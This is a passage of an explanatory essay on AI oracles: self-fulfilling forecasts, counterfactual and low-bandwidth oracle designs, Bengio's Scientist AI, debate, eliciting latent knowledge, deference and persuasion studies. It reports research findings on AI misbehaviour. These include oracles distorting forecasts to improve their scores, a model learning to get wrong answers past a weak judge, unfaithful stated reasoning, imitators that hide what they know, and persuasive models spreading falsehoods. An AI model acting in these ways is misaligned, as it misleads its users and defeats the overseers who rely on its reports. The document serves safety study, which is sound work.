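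A calmer bank shows how. Its only fixed point is 20%, and each time the oracle moves its forecast by four percentage points, the real chance of failure moves by one. An honest forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the oracle says 5% instead, the real chance falls to 16.25%, and the expected score is

(0.05 − 0.1625)² + 0.1625 × 0.8375 ≈ 0.149

The oracle gets a better score by understating the danger by a factor of three, because its reassurance makes the outcome a little more certain.

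Oesterheld and colleagues also give a formula for a bank run with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting that formula into the Brier score shows that none of the three gets the best expected score.

| Forecast of failure | Real chance after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle does best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, which is both untrue and the most damaging thing it could say.

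Oracles with little influence have less to gain. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the results give a simple limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the real probability:

error ≤ s/2

Here s is the most the real probability can move for each one-point change in the forecast. At the calmer bank s is 0.25, so the error can't exceed 12.5 points, and the actual error was 11.25. An oracle that only a few people consult would have an s close to zero, but it could become less honest as it grew popular.

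Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes and found that errors above 5 to 10% were common. These toy models contained no AI system, so they show that the incentive allows errors of this size, but not how often real forecasts would be wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but it must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained this way might be inaccurate wherever the reward was small. The rule can also still favor some fixed points over others, so an oracle could choose the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates,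 no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a minimum that rises with the oracle's influence.

Changing what the system optimises works better. It can take the public's reaction to its last forecast as given, find the most accurate forecast for that situation, and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this process ends at a fixed point without the system ever comparing forecasts by their effects. With the three-point bank, a system that starts at 50% ends at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank's survival then depends on where somebody happened to start the process, which is not much better than having it depend on the score.

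### Relevance can be self-fulfilling too

This problem does not matter for much of what a sorting system would judge. A verdict on the origin of COVID-19, for example, cannot change where the virus came from. The problem is greater for forecasts, and may be greatest for judgements of relevance.

Suppose a developer rewards a system for giving high ranks to papers that later become influential. Researchers look at the top of the list first, so papers there will attract more citations than equally good ones further down. The system would then seem to have judged well, even if it had picked at random among the decent papers. To find out whether it can recognise important work, somebody would have to record its rankings, hide them from readers, and see which papers later became influential.

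### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The first of two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) also relies on hiding answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely capable, acts to maximize its reward, and could say at least one thing that would lead people to give it more control. They then look for reward rules under which it would still answer honestly.

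Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, randomly chosen share of questions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. On all other questions, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read what it wrote. The rule is

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Answers that people read always earn nothing, so the oracle can't gain by influencing readers. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer.

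For the bank, the oracle estimates the chance of failure if no forecast is announced. This may be what a regulator wants, since it shows how much danger there is before anyone panics. Similarly, engineers responsible for a weak dam need to know what will happen if they do nothing. But customers deciding whether to withdraw their money after hearing the forecast need to know the chance of failure now that it has been announced, which the oracle hasn't estimated.

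Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the difference between hidden and published forecasts with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company earned its normal profit if the forecast stayed hidden. If investors saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a published forecast of 6 raised a normal profit of 6 to 7.8. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero with training, but its error on published forecasts did not.

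The design also needs ground truth. An oracle can usefully say whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment whenever its answer is hidden. Nobody could score its answer on the origin of COVID-19, so it would have no incentive to get that right. It would also learn slowly, because if the operators hid one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions would produce only 100 scored answers. And whoever asked a hidden question would get no answer, even from a second oracle, because the first oracle's answer could then depend on how people reacted to the second's.

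Developers can get some of the same benefit more easily by training on past events. Once July is over, a system that has seen nothing published after June can forecast July's events without affecting them. Forethought describes practice forecasts about the next day's news, which would be similarly safe if nobody read them before they were scored.

### Picking from a short list

In the second design, people do read the answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a short list that they have checked in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. If the question is which of n stocks will do best next week, the reward could be

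reward = (n − rank of the chosen stock) / (n − 1)

If an oracle picks from ten stocks, it earns a reward of 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. It must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but do damage together.

A short list prevents an oracle from writing a long, persuasive message, but it does little to protect the bank. "The bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" could both seem harmless on a list, and the first could still cause a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this, and say the design works worst for questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

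The design does suit one part of a sorting system's job, choosing among projects. If a funder wants to know which research proposal is most promising, it can fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This comparison can even be subjective. But the funder has to pay for a second grant, and it takes years before the oracle learns anything.

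The limit on length is harder to work within. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a safe message of five bits, which allows 32 different answers. Choosing twelve claims from the forty thousand in the imaginary egg encyclopedia takes about 155 bits, even if people wrote every claim. A cautious operator could ask for one claim at a time from twelve lists of 32, but someone would first have to cut the forty thousand claims down to 384, which is most of the work the oracle was supposed to do.

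### An oracle with no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit what a reward-seeking system can gain by influencing its readers. Bengio instead hopes to train a system that never develops goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind this system, called the Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true.

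The first difference from ordinary training is that most text is turned into a record of who said what, where and when. An advertisement claiming that eggs are harmless enters the data as "an egg producer claimed in 2025 that eggs are harmless", which is true even if eggs are harmful. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs count as plain facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the system has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Users can then ask how likely it is that eggs are harmless, whereas an ordinary language model has learned mainly what people say about eggs.

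The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with many possible explanations of the world, favouring simple ones, and reweighting them by how well they fit the data. If egg producers would praise eggs whether or not eggs were safe, their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability that eggs are safe, however often they repeat it. No real system can compute this posterior exactly, so training can only bring the predictor closer to it.

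Under a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for anything that happens because people used its answers. Developers therefore can't choose between two versions by comparing how many errors each made after release. The predictor can still learn about consequences, but it can't learn to prefer some over others.

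When an answer might affect the outcome, separate software asks the predictor a series of conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced 30%. It then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = probability of failure, given that the system announces q

For the first bank, both 30% and 98% qualify. The surrounding software, not the predictor, chooses which one people see. It follows written rules that outsiders can inspect, and one rule could be to pick the safer answer.

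That makes the decision visible, but somebody still has to write a good rule. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, suggests choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain answer, the rule works well for the first bank, where it selects 30% over 98%. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, it selects 60%, although announcing 10% would be just as accurate and far better for the customers. So a neutral rule can still do harm, because it ignores consequences. *The Scientist AI* also describes getting accurate answers to the conditional questions as an open problem.

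### What the guarantee covers

The safety argument starts from a predictor with random settings, which is too incompetent to pursue anything. Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on how likely training is to turn it into a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with the same training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and training could multiply it a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are invented, and the proof doesn't supply real ones, so the result is only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking that R and C are both small.

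The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. A filter, which Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much harm each answer might do and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the harm repeatedly, in a consistent pattern that is very unlikely to arise by chance. The case for a small C is that training never rewards the effects of answers, so it does not directly favour such a pattern.

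However, a single answer may be enough to cause a bank run. The argument covers harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, and the 98% forecast isn't even mistaken. The guardrail and the rule for choosing between fixed points therefore have to protect the bank.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, attempts to trick the system, interactions between several predictors, or agents that developers build around the predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. Their formal version of consequence invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they haven't yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. The system might also hold beliefs that it can't put into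 words and that no question would reveal.

So far the case is mostly mathematical. The 2026 theory lists what the data processing must achieve but doesn't include a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. In the interview Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio describes two kinds. One would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would retrain an existing large model on the new data, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. He expects that version to be safe enough anyway, and it is probably the one people would see first.

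LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, since training would penalize errors big enough to be dangerous. But it isn't true of the whole system, because readers don't get the answers that the guardrail withholds.

Critics doubt that the theory would work in practice and worry that the design will arrive too late to matter. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, asks whether a system that learned what a fact looks like from mathematics and computer programs could apply the idea to psychology or politics. Bengio replies that if it couldn't, its probabilities would stay far from 0 and 1. Those probabilities would reflect the system's uncertainty, but a sorting system that was unsure about most social questions wouldn't be much use to a voter.

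Wiblin also explains why many safety researchers would rather patch existing systems. If patches could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect design could then remove only the remaining 10. This is a good argument about what the next researcher should work on, provided patches work that well. Bengio doubts that patches will keep working as systems become more capable, and wants people to try both approaches.

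### When the system must also choose what to show

A predictor can put a probability on each of the forty thousand egg claims, but something still has to pick the twelve the woman sees. In LawZero's design, a second component called the generator proposes explanations and directs attention to what matters. Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the probability estimator must be neutral, and that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator will judge them fairly.

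That works for arguments, since a bad one has a weak step that the estimator can mark down. But a one-sided list of facts can mislead a reader even though every fact in it is true and would pass the estimator's check. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same design, summarizes Bengio as saying that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That is reassuring for a guardrail, but a sorting system withholds nearly everything it knows, so its readers need some assurance about what it leaves out.

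The estimator could help if it were applied to the whole list. The software might use it to predict what this woman would believe after reading these twelve claims, and choose the list that brought her closest to the estimator's own probability. But the software would then be selecting answers for their effect on a person, which the design tried to keep out of the predictor, though the aim would at least be written down where others could read it.

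There are also more than 10⁴⁶ possible lists of twelve. A program that searches through that many for the best predicted effect will tend to find lists where the prediction is wrong. Bengio raises the same problem with agents, which might find actions that a guardrail misjudges. He proposes having the system estimate how far to trust each answer and reject the doubtful ones, and training both parts together so that neither learns to exploit the other.

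Training the system to judge relevance could break the rule against rewarding consequences. Clicks, satisfaction surveys and delayed judgements all reflect how an answer affected its readers, so using any of them to train the predictor would give it an incentive to influence people.

Paying people to read everything on a question and pick claims from it would avoid this problem. They would make their choices before the system gave any answers, so the choices could be added to the fixed data. The system would then predict which claims such readers would pick, and would not be rewarded for what its own readers did next. It would still reproduce the paid readers' tastes and blind spots. The guarantee therefore covers each probability on the page, but the fairness of the whole page depends on the paid readers and on the rules in the surrounding software.

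### Tools and agents

People debated whether a machine could simply inform them long before they had a predictor to test. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that advanced AI would act on goals of its own. He pointed to Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it. The driver can ignore the route, and the software does nothing to change her mind. Karnofsky thought much more capable systems could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and then explaining the result to a person.

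Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that maps are an easy case. Drivers know what they want from a route and can see roughly what following it will involve. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of effects that nobody could check, and a readable summary would have to leave most of them out. He didn't claim that tools were impossible, but he thought whoever built one would still have to solve the hard problem of getting it to recognise which effects people care about. The difficulty of choosing twelve claims about eggs suggests that he was right about this, even for a system with no goals.

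Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. A person who has to approve every step slows the work down, so businesses will pay for systems that act without asking. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

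The market has mostly moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Bengio concedes in the interview that the world is demanding and building them, and he now plans one himself. A program could use his predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm, then carry out the best one. Wiblin notes that critics once cited this as a flaw in the plan, since it shows how easily a good oracle can be turned into an agent. Karnofsky's tool would also become an agent if a short program carried out its recommendations.

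Yet knowledge evidently didn't bring much skill at acting on it. Wiblin recalls that a year or two earlier, some models knew a great deal but struggled to find their way around a web page, and needed a lot of extra training before they could act usefully. Companies added that skill because customers wanted it, which supports Gwern's point about money more than the idea that any capable system must become an agent.

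His claim that acting makes a system more capable is plausible even in sorting. The AI reviewer at the AAAI conference used web searches and code, which is already slightly more than the strict definition of an oracle allows. But these are narrow actions, and developers can permit them without rewarding the system for what readers do with its answer. Bengio makes a related distinction between predicting well from the available evidence and deciding which new evidence to gather. A predictor can estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment, and people can then decide whether to run it.

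Agents may also create demand for oracles. Wiblin suggests that banks and armed forces might accept a less capable system if it were more dependable, and Bengio expects them to use early versions of the Scientist AI. Bengio also wants companies to use the predictor to check what their agents are about to do. According to Wiblin, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself in April 2026 because it had found other models less capable of the job. If Anthropic had doubts about Mythos as an agent, it had much the same reason to doubt it as a monitor. A separate predictor might miss things that Mythos would catch, but it would not have been trained to achieve results in the world, so it would have less reason to ignore another system's misconduct.

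## How people can check an oracle and what relying on it does to them

An oracle is most useful on the questions where people are least likely to notice its mistakes. The woman with high cholesterol gains little by asking how much protein an egg contains, because she can look that up. She would gain far more by asking whether forty conflicting studies, taken together, show that eggs are bad for her heart, but she can't tell a good answer to that question from a plausible bad one. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it had trouble finding another model capable enough to monitor Mythos.

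A more capable oracle may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models of different strengths each argued for one answer, whether or not it was right. Judges agreed more often with the stronger models, which made their judgments less accurate.

### Track records and proofs

People often decide whom to trust by looking at past results. If an oracle's error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is

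(1 − e)ⁿ

This falls below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n. So 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that the oracle is wrong less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind.

The questions people can check are rarely a fair sample of the ones they ask. Suppose an oracle judges 10,000 claims, of which people can eventually check 2,000. It is wrong about 1% of those and 15% of the other 8,000. Its public record would be 99% correct, but it would have made 1,220 mistakes, of which people would discover only 20.

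Researchers can narrow this gap with sandwiching, a method that grew out of a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They choose questions that specialists can answer, give them to non-specialists helped by an AI system, and see whether they do as well as the specialists. The participants are in the same position as the woman with her forty studies, except that somebody knows the answers. Even if a method of checking works in these tests, people still have to assume that it works on questions no specialist can answer.

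In mathematics, the strongest check is a proof checked in Lean, which doesn't depend on how often the oracle has been right. Nobody can state in Lean that eggs are bad for the heart, though a proof could cover part of the argument, such as the formula that combines the studies' results.

### Reasons that people can inspect

An oracle could also show its reasons. Marchal and colleagues at Google think that, besides linking to sources, a system should report which evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting findings, and what would make its conclusion false. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. If an oracle listed one large trial in people with high cholesterol as something that would reverse its verdict on eggs, a critic would know what to look for.

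But a model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the models used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models are old now, but the test shows why a clear explanation is weak evidence by itself.

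Visible reasoning might even make people check less. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text such as "I assumed X, but on reflection I prefer Y" makes a system look like something that deliberates. This alone doesn't make people rely on it, since they wouldn't ask just any thinking human to calculate a dose. But many people believe that machines are objective and cleverer than they are. When a system also seems to deliberate, they think it can make a judgement for them and that they would be wise to let it.

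Lack and colleagues cite suggestive experiments by other researchers but ran none themselves. In one, clinicians saw explanations for an AI's output that contradicted medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in an answer. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for their reasons.

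This seems to contradict Marchal and colleagues, but an oracle could satisfy both groups by showing evidence rather than a story about its thinking. The woman can open a trial report and see how many people took part, but she has nothing to check the story against. Lack and colleagues also point out that doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Hospitals can test an AI that reads scans in the same way. Testing an oracle like this is harder when nobody will ever learn whether its answers were right.

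### Two systems arguing before a judge

One proposal is to have a second capable system find faults in the first one's answers. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Only the winner earns a reward. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

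Debate could also save the judge a lot of reading. Suppose two systems disagree about what a 1,024-page record shows. The honest one asks its opponent which half contains the decisive evidence, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single page, which the judge can read. This works only if the honest system can find the mistake. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate.

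Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim, for instance that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. Debate made their judgements more accurate, but the single adviser didn't. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

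People were overconfident after both. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so after a debate people's confidence was only slightly more useful than that, and after a single adviser it was less useful.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and recruited 507 people across five experiments. The debates were about obscure technologies such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about the technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate, and chose again. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges.

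| Judge | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, obscure technologies (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

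The 16-point gain for people is encouraging, but it took them from worse than guessing to somewhat better than guessing. Those who were most confident after the debate did better. In Carro and colleagues' study, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but these were barely a quarter of the total. Combined votes from several people, weighted by confidence, were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Letting people discuss the debate first added nothing.

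AI judges gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, a small open model, both did worse after debate, but only Gemma's decline was too large to be due to chance. Panels of three copies of the same model fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus, while panels of seven varied models rose from 58% to 64% with discussion. In the same-model panels, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they had been right.

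Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed high. That steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because developers without known correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

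The critic also had to be restrained, because without a word limit it wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, whether the critic was right or wrong. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also excluded objections that need more space.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often, but every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew.

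### What a system knows and what people would believe

Suppose a machine guards a diamond in a vault and has a detailed internal model of everything that happens there. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The machine's model includes the theft, but a person watching the screen still sees a diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use this example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) to explain why it is hard to train a system to say what it knows.

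The obvious method is to ask "Is the diamond still there?" in many situations and reward the machine when its answer matches a person's. This would reward an honest reporter, which answers from the internal model, but also an imitator, which predicts what a person watching the screen would conclude. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, and then the imitator gets the reward, so more data from the same people wouldn't help.

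An oracle could learn to imitate people in the same way. It might detect from odd patterns in the data that a famous egg trial was fraudulent, but if the people who rated its answers trusted the trial, it would have scored better by treating it as sound. Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to avoid this by treating what people say as evidence about the world rather than as the right answer.

Researchers have also tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. A simple statistical test on that activity could still pick out the right answers, recovering 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, or 75% on questions harder than those used to build the test. The result is promising,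 but the researchers had planted the mistakes themselves and knew the right answers. With a real oracle, nobody could be sure whether such a test had found the system's knowledge or what people tend to believe.

### Tests for bias and good habits

People can detect some of an oracle's faults even when nobody knows the right answer. Forethought suggests testing whether an AI favours the company that made it by describing the same scenario twice and changing only the company's name. If the AI judges a safety lapse to be minor at its developer but alarming at a rival, its judgment is faulty whichever verdict is correct. But the test would miss a system that is equally wrong about both companies.

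Forethought also proposes a "pedantic mode", in which a system must avoid statements that a careful reader could take to be false. To test it, another program would list everything such a reader might infer from an answer and check each item against sources. "Heart patients eat more eggs" might be true and still fail, because readers could infer that eggs caused the disease. The test wouldn't catch a misleading choice of facts if each was clear and true. Developers will also train their systems to do well on any fixed test, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

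Marchal and colleagues combine many such checks into a framework with three requirements for trusting a system. The first is competence. Besides knowing facts, a system should be able to distinguish an established fact from an inference, an opinion or a guess, explain why experts disagree, and recognise when a question is settled despite noisy dissent. When one fact changes, it should update others that depend on it. For example, learning of a new pope should change what it says about the Church's likely positions. The second requirement is falsifiability, which the system's account of its evidence is meant to provide. The third is epistemic virtue, which means being truthful, admitting ignorance and changing its mind for good reasons. They would judge virtue by what the system does, whatever is going on inside it.

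The framework helps people distinguish a lack of competence, as when a chatbot names last year's prime minister as the current one, from a lack of virtue, as when it abandons a correct answer at the first objection. It helps less with the hardest questions, where a system knows more than people do. Marchal and colleagues would then judge the system's reasoning by whether it is plausible, testable and consistent. An imitator could make a false conclusion look plausible and consistent, so detecting the error would depend largely on whether anybody could run the tests.

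### When to take an oracle's word

Even a well-tested oracle will sometimes disagree with the person using it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) asks what that person should then believe. One answer is that the oracle's verdict should replace the person's own reasons. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism, and Linda Zagzebski and others have defended a similar view about human experts. The argument for it is that if a system is right 95% of the time and you are right 80% of the time, mixing your judgement with its verdict will usually make you less accurate than accepting the verdict.

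Lange thinks three familiar objections to this view are stronger when the authority is a machine. First, an authority may not know something that you know, and an AI's impressive record encourages people to assume that it has considered everything. Second, people who trust a bad authority may have no way to find out, especially if the same system chooses what they read. Third, someone who replaces their own reasons with a bare verdict understands less than before, even if the verdict is right. The third objection is partly dated because chatbots now give reasons at length, but those may not be the reasons that produced the verdict.

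He proposes instead that a verdict should count as strong evidence alongside everything else a person knows. In practice, the user should defer by default and hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- The system has shown bias or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

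Suppose a cardiologist uses a system that is right about 95% of heart scans, and half the patients she sends for scans have a narrowed artery. The system says that one patient's arteries are clear. She looks at the same scan and suspects a narrowing. On her own she is right 80% of the time. A preemptionist would tell her to ignore her own reading and put the chance of clear arteries at 95%. If she weighs both readings, and their errors are independent, the odds are

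(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 4.75 to 1

That gives an 83% chance that the arteries are clear. Both views lead to the same diagnosis, though she would be less sure of it under Lange's. If a blurred image misled her and the system could read it despite the blur, her reading adds little information and 95% is closer to the truth.

Suppose she finds an older scan from another hospital, which the system never saw, and it raises the odds of a narrowing 40-fold. Even if she ignores her own reading, the odds of clear arteries fall to 19 to 40, a probability of 32%. A strict preemptionist would still say 95% and might send a sick man home. Under Lange's fourth exception, she should investigate, which is clearly better.

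The exception is easy to abuse, because people can nearly always think of something the system might have missed. If the cardiologist accepted the system's verdicts on 1,000 scans, 950 would be right. If she overrode 60 of them and was right 20 times, she would correct 20 mistakes and introduce 40, leaving 930 right. Her overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Hospitals could check this by recording every override and what happened to the patient.

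Lange's rule is also closer to preemptionism than he suggests. He says that people should weigh the verdict with their own reasons, but under his rule they should defer unless one of the four exceptions applies. That is probably sensible for a busy doctor, but most of the time she would be accepting verdicts instead of practising her own judgement, so the rule may do less to preserve her skill than Lange hopes. He thinks few current systems deserve this much trust, and that narrow, well-tested ones for reading medical images come closest.

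### What AI answers do to people's beliefs

Experiments suggest that users don't weigh evidence as carefully as Lange recommends. In a study led by DeVerna, *Fact-checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (2024), more than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, and some of them saw fact checks by an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but said it was unsure about most of the true ones. Overall, its checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact checks did. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it said it was unsure.

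That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the reaction to "unsure" still matters for any oracle that abstains. Readers apparently took the lack of a verdict as a mild endorsement. A later study, *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), had better results. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand showed fact checks by Grok and Perplexity to about 1,600 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. Reactions to Grok split along party lines when people knew which system had written the check.

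Conversation can change firm beliefs. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds of messages, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the model true and one misleading.

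A follow-up that Costello led in 2026 found that truth had no advantage in such conversations. In it, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as well as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, so the protection came from that instruction rather than from participants' ability to spot a bad argument.

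*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that methods that made AI models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Packing in factual claims worked best. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

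In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone who finds an oracle convincing has therefore learned very little about whether it is right. Developers who train an oracle to convince readers may be training it to mislead them.

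### Losing the ability to check

People need skill to catch an oracle's mistakes, and relying on one may erode that skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In 1,443 examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% after.

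A six-point fall among experienced doctors within months is worrying. But the researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. They also compared only examinations done without AI, so the study can't show whether patients were worse off overall.

Experiments on learners give firmer evidence. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students studying mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*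 (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn a new software library. Those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people have handed mental work to tools since they began to write, usually without becoming stupider. They think the danger comes from letting tools evaluate evidence without a structure that keeps people involved. The hints in the Turkish experiment support this, since students using the same underlying model did much better or worse depending on how it helped them. But nobody has yet followed users of a general oracle long enough to know how it affects their judgement. Marchal and colleagues expect such effects could take years to appear.

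### Whether people must find the truth themselves

Some critics would object even to an oracle that left everyone's skills intact. *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do*, from the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, builds on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. Mill argued that silencing an opinion deprives people of whatever truth it contains or, if it is false, of the understanding they would gain by answering it. The institute concludes that seeking truth is something people do by testing their beliefs against one another. On this view, an oracle whose answers nobody questions doesn't seek truth, even when its answers are right.

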